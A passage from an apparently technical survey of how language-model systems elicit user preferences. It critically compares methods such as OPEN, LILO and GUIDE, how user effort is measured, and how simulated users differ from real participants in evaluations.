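The personas form a particle filter, a standard way to approximate a posterior that has no exact formula. Drawing new personas after each answer keeps the probability from piling up on a single one. (The formula for this step in the paper's appendix averages the personas' probabilities instead of their tastes. That average would be the same whatever the reader answered, so it is presumably a slip in the notation.)

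GPT-4's ranking enters through the prior. The weight on topic i starts as a normal distribution with mean zero, multiplied by

1.2 − 0.12i.

If the first topic has i = 0, the multiplier falls from 1.2 for the first topic to 0.12 for the last. Counting from 1 would give the last topic a multiplier of zero, and the program could never learn that anyone cared about it. As in the version that Eichelbeck and colleagues adapted for choosing a home, the ranking affects only the likely size of a weight, not its sign. The program therefore tends to start with questions about highly ranked topics, because it has the most to learn about them. This puts a reader devoted to the last topic at a disadvantage, since a weight of 1 on that topic is more than eight standard deviations from the mean if the normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1 before scaling.

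### Six combinations of questions and predictor

Handa and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each condition through an online platform. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of New York Times articles, based on the headline and opening. The researchers had picked the 30 articles by hand, on subjects ranging from the week's recipes to the fighting in Myanmar, and paired them at random. Every participant saw the same 15 pairs.

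The score is time-integrated delta accuracy, or TIDA. After each answer, the learner predicts all 15 test choices. Delta accuracy is the share it gets right minus the share it got right before the first answer, and TIDA is the area under that difference over time. Like the area measure Li and colleagues used for GATE, TIDA rewards early progress. But it uses plain accuracy, so a learner can't improve its score by making the same guesses with more confidence.

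The paper presents the six scores as a bar chart, and its text describes their order.

| Questions | Predictor | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen by OPEN, worded by GPT-4 | Fitted weights | 44 | Highest score |
| Pairs chosen by GPT-4 | Fitted weights | 48 | Lower than with OPEN's pairs |
| Pairs chosen by OPEN, shown as lists of numbers | Fitted weights | 39 | Much lower than with GPT-4's wording |
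| Pairs chosen by OPEN, worded by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 44 | Lower than with fitted weights |
| Pairs chosen by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 41 | Far lower than with open-ended questions |
| Open-ended questions by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 39 | Best with GPT-4 as predictor, but below full OPEN |

The chart's error bars show one standard error, which makes differences look more certain than they are. If the bars of two separate groups of similar size just fail to overlap, the p-value is still about 0.16.

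### What each exchange changed

With OPEN's questions, fitted weights predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. Handa and colleagues report 44 people in each condition and describe the questions as the same, so the two predictors probably worked from the same conversations. That would make the comparison more reliable than one between separate groups. But GPT-4 replaced both the belief update and the prediction, so the result doesn't show which it did badly. Qiu and colleagues later separated the two in their flight task and found that a small language model was poor at both.

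TIDA may also have favoured the fitted weights, because it measures only improvement over each predictor's starting accuracy. With a prior centred on zero, the fitted model initially has no basis for preferring one article to another, so it should start near 50%. GPT-4 can predict before the first question that more people want recipes than news from Myanmar. Suppose the fitted model climbed steadily from 50% to 65% over the five minutes while GPT-4 climbed from 60% to 70%. The fitted model's TIDA would be 50% larger than GPT-4's, although GPT-4 had predicted better throughout. This bias affects only comparisons between different predictors.

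The comparison between OPEN's pairs and GPT-4's is therefore safer, because both conditions used fitted weights to make predictions and the same kind of topic list. OPEN's pairs did better. One participant who answered GPT-4's pairs complained that it never compared their earlier choices with each other. If a reader has picked science over sport and politics over food, it is still unclear whether they prefer science or politics, and a program that tracks weights can detect this. GPT-4 may have avoided such questions because its prompt included an instruction to address aspects of the reader's preferences that it had not already covered. A prompt without that instruction might have narrowed the gap.

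Participants did not notice the problem while answering. They rated GPT-4's pairs as covering their preferences well, then lowered that rating considerably after seeing the test articles.

Removing GPT-4's wording made the results much worse. In that condition, participants saw each option as a list of numbers showing which topics it contained, along with a key to the topics, and had to decode the question themselves. One participant called the task thoroughly confusing. Because decoding takes time, these participants may also have answered fewer questions in their five minutes. The result shows that people need readable questions, but a fixed template ("Would you rather read about science and sport, or about politics and food?") would also have been readable, and the study did not include one. The study also didn't separate the effect of the wording from that of the invented headlines, which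 could help people picture an article or distract them with details that the ten topics don't capture.

Handa and colleagues conclude that OPEN outperforms existing methods based on Bayesian experimental design, which selects questions by expected information gain. The condition with lists of numbers represented those methods, but it still used GPT-4's topics, GPT-4's ranking and GPT-4's ratings of the test articles. No condition used topics written by a person, although a designer could easily have based a similar list on a newspaper's sections, such as politics, sport and food. The study also did not test OPEN without GPT-4's ranking, so the contribution of the prior is unknown.

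### Open-ended questions and fitted weights

When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than pairs chosen by either OPEN or GPT-4, even though participants complained that GPT-4 repeated itself and ignored parts of their answers. Fitted weights predicted better than GPT-4 for one way of asking, so it would be natural to combine them with open-ended questions. Handa and colleagues could not do this because the Bradley–Terry model accepts only choices between options.

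The open-ended result has two possible explanations, and the six conditions can't distinguish them. Free-text answers may contain more information about the reader, in which case they should help a fitted model too, and the missing combination could beat full OPEN. Or GPT-4 may simply be better at using a sentence like "I love science and avoid politics" than at inferring the same thing from a dozen choices. A fitted model already handles choices well, so in that case it would gain much less from free text.

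Handa and colleagues said they would release their anonymised data. A researcher could then have a language model translate each answer in the 39 open-ended conversations into evidence about the ten topics, fit the weights, and predict the same 15 choices without recruiting new participants.

The test format also suited OPEN. In both its questions and the test, people choose between two articles, whereas in GATE's test they said whether they would read a single article. Someone who reads everything and someone who reads almost nothing can make the same choice in every pair, so weights learned from pairs can't predict whether a person would read an article unless the program also learns a threshold. An open-ended conversation can reveal how much someone reads, but that information doesn't improve the score on a test made of pairs.

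### Learned weights and people's own rankings

Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten topics by importance. They converted each ranking into weights, using either equal steps or an exponential scale, and used those weights to predict the test choices. OPEN's learned weights predicted better. Rankings derived from the learned weights also did worse than the weights themselves, so some of the loss came from reducing weights to ranks.

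For example, a reader might have weights of 2 on politics, 0.5 on science, 0.4 on sport and 0.3 on food. An article about politics would score 2 and one about science and sport would score 0.9, so the reader would pick politics 75% of the time. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, based on the ranking alone, would give the articles scores of 4 and 5, which reverses the prediction. Exponential weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would correct it, but they would fail for a reader with the same ranking and nearly equal weights, such as 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, who would prefer the article about science and sport.

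A ranking by importance also has no clear place for a topic the reader dislikes. Someone who dislikes sport and someone who is indifferent to it might both put it last. Poor predictions from rankings therefore don't prove that people misjudge their own tastes. Handa and colleagues suggest that written specifications such as prompts may have the same weakness, but they did not test prompts, which can state both dislikes and degrees of interest.

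### Turning free text into comparisons

Later methods do feed free text to a fitted model. In *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates the user's text into comparisons that the fitted model can use. The user is tuning a technical system, for example choosing a neural network design by its accuracy, speed and size.

After each round of trials, the language model asks questions and the user answers in free text. The language model then uses the whole conversation to judge which result in each pair the user would prefer. From these judgements, a Gaussian process estimates a smooth utility function and its own uncertainty, using a formula for noisy choice much like Bradley–Terry. A standard search rule then selects the next designs to try.

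After 32 trials there are 496 pairs of results. If the user says that speed matters more than anything else, the language model can judge most of those pairs from that one remark, whereas a direct comparison by the user settles only one pair.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested LILO on ten simulated problems, including car safety and office temperature. Llama 3.3 70B played both the assistant and the user. Over eight rounds, LILO found better designs than methods that received exact ratings or error-free comparisons, with the clearest lead in the early rounds. One message could outperform as many as 8 to 16 comparisons or ratings. The other methods caught up in later rounds, and this was clearer in longer runs.

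The study also tested a version of LILO that kept the language model's judgements and the Gaussian process but had the language model, instead of the search rule, propose the next designs. This version did worse than the original LILO, as did a language model that worked directly from the conversation. Both started well when the quantities had meaningful names, but generally made little further progress. In another test, having the language model rate each result from 0 to 1 gave a less reliable utility model than having it compare results in pairs.

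The tests probably overstate how informative a real user's message would be, since the simulated user received a written description of its own utility function. People may not be able to describe their trade-offs so precisely. But the rival methods received error-free answers, which real users wouldn't give either.

The translation also has a statistical weakness. In the main tests, the language model made 64 judgements per round, all based on the same few messages. If it misread one sentence, many judgements could be wrong in the same direction. The Gaussian process allows for random errors in individual judgements but treats the judgements as independent evidence, so its predictions can be overconfident when the language model has misread a message.

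*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) included studies with human participants, though it concerns robot movement. The method learns a shared numerical representation of movements and of remarks comparing them, then uses the remarks to learn a reward function. Compared with learning from people's choices between movements, it received subjective scores 23.9% higher on average and was 11.3% more time-efficient. These gains support using free text in fitted models, but remarks about news are seldom as simple as "slower", which refers to one measurable quantity.

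*From Weights to Words* keeps the choices and lets people correct what the program infers from them. After each choice, participants confirm or edit provisional statements of what the model would conclude. The average of these responses becomes the centre of a normal prior on the weights, and the program then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the choices. The edits help because choices alone often don't show which feature mattered. If someone picks a short science article over a long sports article, an edit can establish whether they chose it for its subject or its length. The statements act as a prior, so enough contrary choices can still overrule them.

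### LM-written features compared with measured ones

Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, argue that OPEN's weak point is its dependence on good features. A language model can list features that sound plausible but don't predict anyone's choices. Their system, which recommends investment portfolios, extends OPEN by tying each preference dimension, such as tolerance for risk, to measured properties of the portfolios. It takes its prior from a survey of American investors. During the conversation, a language model can propose new dimensions, but the program accepts one only if it corresponds to measured properties and adds something new.

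GUIDE also accepts free text. A language model scores how strongly a statement bears on each dimension and in which direction, and the program uses the scores to raise or lower the probability of each set of weights. The program limits how much one statement can change these probabilities. The designers chose the rule that sets the size of the change, and the rule does not model how likely a person with given tastes would be to make that statement. For preferences that weights cannot express, such as refusing any portfolio above a certain risk, GUIDE can record a rule that excludes those portfolios.

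Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on 75 portfolios, with Claude Sonnet 5 playing five investor profiles. They measured regret, the difference in utility between the best portfolio and the recommended one. After one question, average regret was 0.278 for GUIDE, 0.678 for their own implementation of OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL. After five questions, GUIDE's average regret was 0.038, more than 90% below that of either other method.

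The table shows each version's rate of improvement, which is the share of its first-turn regret that it removed per turn until it reached its best score. A method that halves its regret in five turns and then stops improving has a rate of 0.1. Each column after OPEN adds one component to the previous version of GUIDE.

| Simulated investor | OPEN | GUIDE, starting dimensions, pairs only | Plus survey prior | Plus new dimensions | Plus all question types |
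|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, high risk | 0.036 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.237 | 0.316 |
| Mid-career, balanced | 0.023 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.245 | 0.246 |
| Cautious retiree | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0.063 | 0.075 | 0.112 |
| Sustainability-minded | 0.037 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.244 | 0.248 |
| Globally diversified | 0.069 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.281 | 0.128 |

The simplest version of GUIDE improved faster than OPEN for the three conventional investors and more slowly for the two with less common priorities. We would expect this if measured dimensions suit typical users but miss unusual wishes. Letting the language model propose new dimensions then made the largest difference for those two investors. The results therefore support LM-written features more than the criticism of OPEN implies, as long as a program checks the features against real data.

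The results provide less evidence about free text, because the last column adds it together with several other question types, so its own effect is unknown. Regret after the first question was nearly the same without the extra types (0.279). With them, GUIDE did as well or better up to the fifth turn, but for the young investor and the retiree, its regret then fluctuated and the version limited to pairs ended with lower regret.

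The comparison with OPEN was also uneven. GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 for its language tasks, while OPEN and PEBOL used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and did not have the investor survey. The simulated investors' utility was linear in the portfolios' measured properties, which suits GUIDE's dimensions better than topics generated by a language model.

Tiwari and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 on their own, with either open-ended questions or pairs. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner than these language models for the young investor and the retiree. For the other three investors, Tiwari and colleagues describe GUIDE only as competitive. The advantage over GPT-4 that Handa and colleagues found for fitted weights may therefore be smaller with language models from 2026, but a test on portfolios with simulated investors can't show whether this is true for news readers.

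## How much work each method asks of the user

Tests with simulated users mostly measure a user's work by counting questions: up to four in WebShop, five for CAPE and ten for PEBOL. By this measure, clicking on one of two headlines is as much work as writing a paragraph about one's hobbies. Li et al. and Handa et al. instead gave people five minutes with each method. Time accounts for how long answers take, but not how tiring they are to give. Li et al. also mention the number of words typed as a possible measure but did not use it.

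The remaining measure is the user's own opinion. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard workload questionnaire, has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. *Just Like This* (2026), a study of graphics interfaces, uses all six. The GATE and OPEN studies used only mental demand. Before seeing the test items, participants rated how mentally demanding the conversation had been, from 1 (very little) to 7 (very high). In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), people rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that a method takes a lot of mental effort. These differences make ratings hard to compare across studies.

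### Weighing effort against errors

Li and colleagues define a good method as one that minimises, on average over users,

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s)).

Here s is everything the user supplied and C(s) is what it cost them, for example in words typed. A measures how far the model's predictions f̂(s) are from the user's real judgements f. The weights α and β set the importance of effort and of errors. (In a less formal version of the objective, the paper uses the same two letters the other way round.)

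If one minute of questions leaves an error rate of 30% and five minutes leaves 24%, the four extra minutes remove six percentage points of error. They are worthwhile only for someone willing to spend 40 seconds on each point. Li and colleagues fixed the time at five minutes and compared the predictions, so they did not have to decide how much a point is worth. They state that they did not optimise the objective, so their study does not establish how long a conversation should last.

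*When to Ask a Question* (2026) does set an exchange rate. In its model, a user has n yes-or-no preferences. The language model learns k of them by asking, guesses the others and gets B wrong, which gives the user a utility of

n − k − B.

A question therefore lowers utility as much as a wrong guess does. If ten preferences are unrelated and every guess is a coin toss, expected utility is 5 with no questions and 4.5 with one, so the assistant should not ask. A question is worth asking only if the answer prevents more than one wrong guess on average, which requires it to help with other preferences too. The equal penalties are an assumption, and the paper also tries other ratios.

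### Ten clicks and four typed answers

Which method looks easier can depend on the measure used. In an invented example, one news reader clicks on ten pairs of headlines and another types four answers. Afterwards, the learner predicts both readers' choices better than before.

| Invented figures | Ten clicks | Four typed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 8 points | 10 points |
| Time spent reading and answering | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
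| Words typed | 0 | 100 |
| Words read | 400 | 80 |
| Gain per question | 0.8 | **2.5** |
| Gain per minute | **4.0** | 2.5 |
| Gain per word typed | **no typing needed** | 0.10 |
| Gain per word read or typed | 0.02 | **0.06** |

Typed answers produce a larger gain per question, but clicks produce a larger gain per minute. Clicks also produce more gain per word typed, but less if the words the user reads are counted too. If the program takes 15 seconds to prepare each question, the clicks take 4.5 minutes in total and the typed answers take 5, so typing then produces more gain per minute (2.0, compared with 1.8 for clicks). Dictating answers would save time only on the typed ones.

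When Li and colleagues replaced people with simulated users, they had no answering times, so they measured effort by the number of turns. By this measure, a one-word reply took as much effort as a long one.

### Mental demand in the two news studies

In GATE, people generally rated answering questions as less demanding than writing a description, and never as clearly more demanding. The difference was largest for yes-or-no questions and judging examples. Li and colleagues do not single out open-ended questions as easy, though these gave the best predictions for news. A designer may therefore have to choose between the most informative questions and the least tiring ones.

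The paper's abstract also claims that interactive questioning took less effort than labelling examples, but the results section compares the ratings only with those for written descriptions. That comparison is slightly uneven because people who wrote a description could submit it as soon as they finished, whereas the chatbot kept asking questions for five minutes. If the writers did finish early, they found writing more demanding even though it took less time.

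Some of this effort may have been useful to the participants. Li and colleagues asked them how much the conversation had raised issues they had not considered. Ratings were higher for moral judgement and email than for news, probably because those two domains have more awkward cases.

Handa and colleagues found similar ratings of mental demand for all their methods, including open-ended questions. They had already tried to keep OPEN's questions easy. In preliminary tests, using ten topics and putting two in each option gave the best balance between mental effort and information.

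The similar ratings are weak evidence that the methods were equally demanding. Each person used only one method, so nobody could compare two. With about 40 people per method and an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two groups' average ratings has a standard error of about a third of a point, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of half a point. Even the group with the confusing task of decoding lists of numbers showed no clear difference in ratings, so a single question at the end may not measure this kind of difficulty.

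### Giving reasons along with choices

Another way to save effort is to get more from each choice. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested this with a parametric learner and a game about picking mushrooms. Each mushroom has six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell) with three possible values each. A list of six weights determines how tasty it is. The researchers compared three kinds of query:

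- a choice between two mushrooms
- the same choice, plus the preferred mushroom on each feature separately
- both of these, plus a description in words of the features that mattered

The learner applies the Bradley–Terry model to the choices between mushrooms and to the feature labels, weighting them equally. It assumes that any feature the person leaves out of a description is irrelevant. If someone chooses a mushroom only for its colour, the learner can swap the other five features between the two mushrooms, in any combination, and assume that the choice would stay the same. One answer then yields up to 31 additional comparisons.

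The assumption that unmentioned features don't matter can fail. If both mushrooms smell the same, a person has no reason to mention smell, even if they care about it. Peng and colleagues therefore swap only values that appear in the pair, which leaves identical smells unchanged. Inventing new smells would teach the learner that smell doesn't matter.

With simulated users who made no mistakes, the full method needed the fewest examples, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. It also outperformed learning from choices alone on a flight-booking task in which real people gave descriptions and GPT-4 converted them into lists of relevant features.

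The researchers recruited 36 people online for the user study, 12 for each kind of query. Participants learned to read the lists of weights and calculate a mushroom's score, then answered 30 queries, five for each of six lists. The researchers trained reward models on the answers and measured how much probability each model gave to the truly best mushroom. Descriptions again led to the most accurate models, especially when few features mattered. Peng and colleagues show this result in learning curves but do not state the size of the gain.

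Afterwards, participants rated four statements from 1 to 7. The statements covered whether choosing was challenging, whether they could accurately communicate which mushroom was best, whether describing their preferences was easy, and whether they felt frustrated. The table compares the two richer kinds of query with choices alone.

| | Choices and feature labels | Choices, feature labels and descriptions |
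|---|---|---|
| Describing preferences | Harder (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| Frustration | Higher (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Total time | Longer (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

Neither group differed significantly from the choice-only group in how accurately people felt they could communicate. Peng and colleagues conclude that descriptions are a more natural way to give feedback than labels for every feature. But people in the last column labeled every feature, as the middle group did, and then also wrote a description. It would be odd if the extra task had made the work quicker and less frustrating, and with 12 people per group, chance is a plausible explanation for the difference. A study of this size has a good chance of detecting only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so the last column doesn't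 show that descriptions add no work.

The researchers also gave participants the weights to work from, so participants did not have to discover what they wanted, which may be the hardest part of describing a real preference. The learning curves are plotted against the number of examples rather than time, so they do not show which kind of query helped the learner most in a given time.

### Whether edits save choices

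*From Weights to Words* comes closer to measuring a reduction in the user's work. In its experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, each making 20 choices. In two of the three conditions, the program also showed three editable statements with each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could confirm or remove each statement, and another could move it to any of five levels. The paper compares a model that used these responses with one fitted to the same people's choices alone.

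| Change in accuracy from the edits | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Choose one of five levels | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

These figures use settings tuned on other participants' data. With the settings used in the experiment, only the first gain remained significant, at 1.8 points.

The model with edits was well ahead after a few choices, but the gap closed as participants made more. Edits can therefore replace some early choices, but the paper does not estimate how many or measure how much work the edits took. Participants had 60 statements to check along with their 20 choices, and they might have made many more choices in the time that checking took. The median session took 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films, but these times cover all three conditions together, along with practice and evaluation. Participants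 did not rate their effort.

A larger improvement required no work from the user. A language model proposed ten dimensions for each domain, such as humour and suspense for films. Restricting the learner to these raised accuracy by 8.1 points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films, compared with restricting it to ten random directions in the text encoder's output, which is a weak baseline. When the comparison was instead with the ten directions along which the options vary most, the proposed dimensions did better on dilemmas and about equally well on films.

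People may still want to make edits that don't improve predictions. Those who confirmed or removed statements about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, even though the model that produced it was no more accurate.

### Long sessions and full questionnaires

Two studies from 2026 used more of the NASA-TLX scales. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compares three ways of setting up an assistive robot for people with paralysis: a questionnaire, choices between two configurations, and spoken or typed feedback in ordinary language. Comparing every pair of configurations would have taken 153 choices, or almost two hours at the participants' rate of roughly 44 seconds per choice. Participants made about 41 choices before the 30-minute limit and became severely fatigued.

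On every scale, using ordinary language was less of a burden than comparing pairs. It took about two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but people found it less mentally and physically demanding. It scored better than the questionnaire on effort and frustration only when the researchers excluded one participant.

The result is weak evidence about learners like OPEN, which choose informative pairs and would not ask about all of them. The figure of 153 is the number of possible pairs among 18 configurations, but if the user's answers are consistent, 54 well-chosen comparisons are always enough to rank all 18. A learner with a good list of features could need even fewer.

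*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compares an interview by a language model with a structured form that people filled in themselves. The interview took longer, but ratings of mental demand and effort did not differ reliably. People felt more successful in the interview and less rushed, with an average temporal demand of 2.8 out of 20 against 3.9 for the form. Time taken and perceived effort can therefore rank the same two methods differently with real users, as they did in the invented example.

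### Reading, waiting, tiring and correcting

Users in GATE and OPEN had five minutes to read and answer questions, but neither study separates reading time from answering time. Long questions may leave users less time to answer, and shortening them would fix this without changing the learning method.

Waiting time is easier to measure, but Li and colleagues don't report it. Some participants in the social media study complained that the interviewer replied slowly. Methods that score many candidate questions before asking one, as in WebShop, could be even slower.

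Five minutes is also too short to show much fatigue. The robot study suggests that half an hour of comparisons can exhaust people, but its users had paralysis and each choice took unusually long. None of these experiments followed people over weeks, when an assistant might ask again whenever their tastes or circumstances changed.

The work of correcting errors could outweigh all of this. Suppose one more minute of questions would raise accuracy by two percentage points. If a bad news recommendation wastes ten seconds, the user recovers that minute after 300 recommendations. If a wrong purchase takes five minutes to return, the user recovers it after ten purchases. The news studies ended with predictions, so no participant had to live with or correct a mistake.

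Clarifying questions can also make people check the assistant's answers less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, ran an experiment with 180 people on six everyday decisions and planted errors in some of the assistant's answers. When the assistant asked clarifying questions first, people felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. People who had been asked questions were more likely to accept an error if it concerned the part of the decision that the questions had addressed. Researchers who measured only time and satisfaction would have concluded that the questions helped.

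## Simulated users and real users

Preference-learning experiments get their answers from four sources: programs with known weights, language models playing users, recorded choices of real people, and live participants. Each source suits some learners better than others, so a learner's lead can depend on the source used.

### Programs with known weights

In the simplest simulation, the experimenter sets a list of weights, and a program picks whichever option scores highest under them. Qiu and colleagues simulated 624 flight users this way. Recommender research has a similar tradition. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes a user's wishes as a set of slot–value pairs, such as (material, cotton) and (sleeves, short), and the recommender has to find items that satisfy them.

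These simulated users give an advantage to a parametric learner that assumes the same features and choice rule used to build them. They also cannot answer open-ended questions. If a learner asks what the shirt is for, a user that consists of two slot–value pairs has no reply, so the experiment cannot reveal any advantage of asking such questions.

The experimenter can reduce the bias by giving some users a preference that the learner cannot represent, such as a wish to leave around midday. The experimenter still knows the true preference exactly and can measure how much misspecification worsens the learner's performance.

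### Language models playing users

A language model simulating a user can answer any question in words, but it may share associations with the learner that real people do not. Suppose shoppers choosing between wool and fleece jumpers ask for "something cosy". Among simulated shoppers who use that word, 80% want wool, because the language model associates "cosy" with wool. A learner built on the same model makes the same association, so it recommends wool and is right 80% of the time. If real shoppers who say "cosy" want wool only half the time, the learner will be right no more often than one that ignores the word and guesses, and it will lose the 30-point lead that the shared association gave it in the simulation.

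Several experiments carry this risk, including the tests of LILO and the WebShop experiment, in which the learner and the simulated user used the same language model.

How much a shared model inflates scores is unknown. The nearest evidence is from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which kept GPT-4o as a customer-service agent and changed the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.8% of tasks when GPT-4o was also the customer, 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sharing a model gave the agent no obvious advantage, but these customers were following written instructions about what to request, which left little room for associations like the one between cosiness and wool. A separate problem is that changing the customer model moved the success rate by about 9 points, which is as large as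 many of the differences between learners in this field.

### Recorded choices

Recorded choices come from real people, but a learner cannot ask those people new questions. With the Swissmetro survey, for example, a learner could decide which of a traveller's nine answers to look at first, but it could not ask a tenth question. *Analyzing and Simulating User Utterance Reformulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2022) considers traditional offline evaluation unsuitable for conversational recommenders for a related reason: their interactions are dynamic.

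Such data works well for comparing priors, belief updates and predictions, because every learner receives the same evidence. It tends to favour parametric learners, since the survey designers had already reduced each option to a few measured features. Language models could also have an advantage if their training data included material about a public dataset.

### Live participants

Live participants can answer new questions and have preferences that nobody wrote for them. But they give noisy answers, and they are expensive, so studies like GATE use at most a few dozen people per method.

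Learners that allow for mistakes have an advantage when users' choices are noisy, while those that start with a good guess about the typical person do better when users have ordinary tastes. The untrained language models started with such a guess about the real travellers in Qiu and colleagues' study.

### When the simulated user has already chosen the product

Many simulations give the user a target item and score the learner on whether it finds that item. Target leakage occurs when the simulated user reveals information about the target that a real user would not. The simulated user may name the product or, less obviously, answer questions about details that a real shopper would not yet have considered.

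Suppose an online shop has 100 rucksacks, and the simulated shopper's prompt describes one of them: 28 litres, grey, with a chest strap, a rain cover and a padded laptop sleeve. The learner asks about these five features, and each answer halves the list. About three rucksacks remain, so a random pick finds the target roughly a third of the time. A real shopper might care about the size and the laptop sleeve but have no view on chest straps. Two useful answers leave 25 rucksacks, and a random pick finds the target 4% of the time. The shopper might be happy with several of the 25, though, so success at finding one target is a poor measure of how well the learner served them.

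Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, measured the obvious kind of leakage, where the target film's title appears in the conversation, in iEvaLM, a simulator in which a language model plays someone looking for a film. Each session starts from a recorded conversation between people, which the simulated user continues for up to five turns. They found the title in some of the recorded conversations and in some of the simulator's replies.

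They tested ChatGPT (a 2023 version of GPT-3.5) and three recommenders trained for conversation, KBRD, BARCOR and UniCRS. First they left out the conversations in which a leaked title had led to a successful recommendation. Then they built a simulator, SimpleUserSim, which receives the target film's attributes but not its title. The table shows how often the target was among ten recommendations on ReDial, a collection of film conversations.

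| Recommender | iEvaLM | iEvaLM, leaked successes left out | SimpleUserSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 22.9% | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| BARCOR | 19.0% | 18.7% | 20.5% |
| UniCRS | 45.4% | 24.5% | 28.4% |
| ChatGPT | 53.9% | 27.1% | 49.0% |

KBRD scored higher than BARCOR with the original simulator but lower in both of the other columns. Leakage can therefore change which method appears better, as well as inflating every score. On a second dataset, KBRD and BARCOR scored about the same with the new simulator.

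The middle column probably exaggerates the effect of leakage, because leaving out successful conversations lowers the success rate, and a recommender might have found some of those films without the leak. ChatGPT's score halves in the middle column but falls by only about 5 points with SimpleUserSim. The last column also reflects more than leakage, because SimpleUserSim responds differently to small talk and still starts from the same recorded conversations.

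Even with the title removed from the prompt, the simulator sometimes leaked the target film by including it in a list of a favourite director's best-known films. Zhu and colleagues also found that a very high share of successful recommendations came in the first turn, before the recommender could use any reply from the simulated user. A high score in such a test is therefore weak evidence that a system elicits preferences well.

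*Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (2024) argues that simulated users with predefined targets reduce the conversation to a guessing game, and proposes ones without targets. *Interplay* trains one language model as the user and another as the recommender. Neither has access to a predetermined item, but they do receive preference summaries and target attributes, so answers about details could still leak. *Re2A* (September 2026) still uses the older design, in which the simulator starts each session with a hidden target item and an instruction to keep it private. The instruction prevents the simulator from naming the item, but the target still determines its answers.

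### How language-model users differ from people

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with people. τ-bench tests customer-service agents on requests such as returning an order or changing a flight, and a program checks whether the agent left the shop's or airline's database in the correct state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose language models, up to 77.8% of the time.

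The simulated customers were easier to help. They gave more information at once and complained less when something went wrong. 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in following the task instructions.

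Zhou and colleagues combined similarity in behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models did not reliably imitate customers better. For example, GPT-5 scored 72.4, below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. The behavioural part of the index relies on word lists and text patterns, so small differences in it mean little.

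Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of the retail tasks. They sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with 39.0% of them on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

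Chance explains part of the first gap. A task on which the agent would succeed 10% of the time has a 59% probability of five straight failures, and would then count as impossible. The second gap is harder to attribute to chance, because the average success rate across all the retail tasks was about 68%, so new simulated runs of the 60% tasks would be more likely to score above 60% than below it. However, each level contained only three tasks.

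The simulation also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with real users and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62% of the failures with real users to the user alone, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. The real users misunderstood instructions or followed only part of them. If a learner cannot recover from one unexpected answer, as the WebShop program cannot, tests with a cooperative simulated user would rarely reveal it.

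These studies mostly measure how people talk rather than what they want. All the participants were acting out written instructions, so neither study can show whether a language model's preferences resemble a person's. Reusens and colleagues found more direct evidence of a difference in preferences, since larger models generally valued hotel features more highly than real guests did.

Film recommendation provides mixed evidence. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) cites earlier studies in which language-model users accepted most suggestions, while real users rejected nearly half. In *Concept* (2024), two human evaluators found that a simulated user accepted a film whose description clearly conflicted with its preferences in only 7.44% of cases. These results are compatible because a simulated user may reject obvious mismatches and still accept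 many films that a real viewer would find uninteresting.

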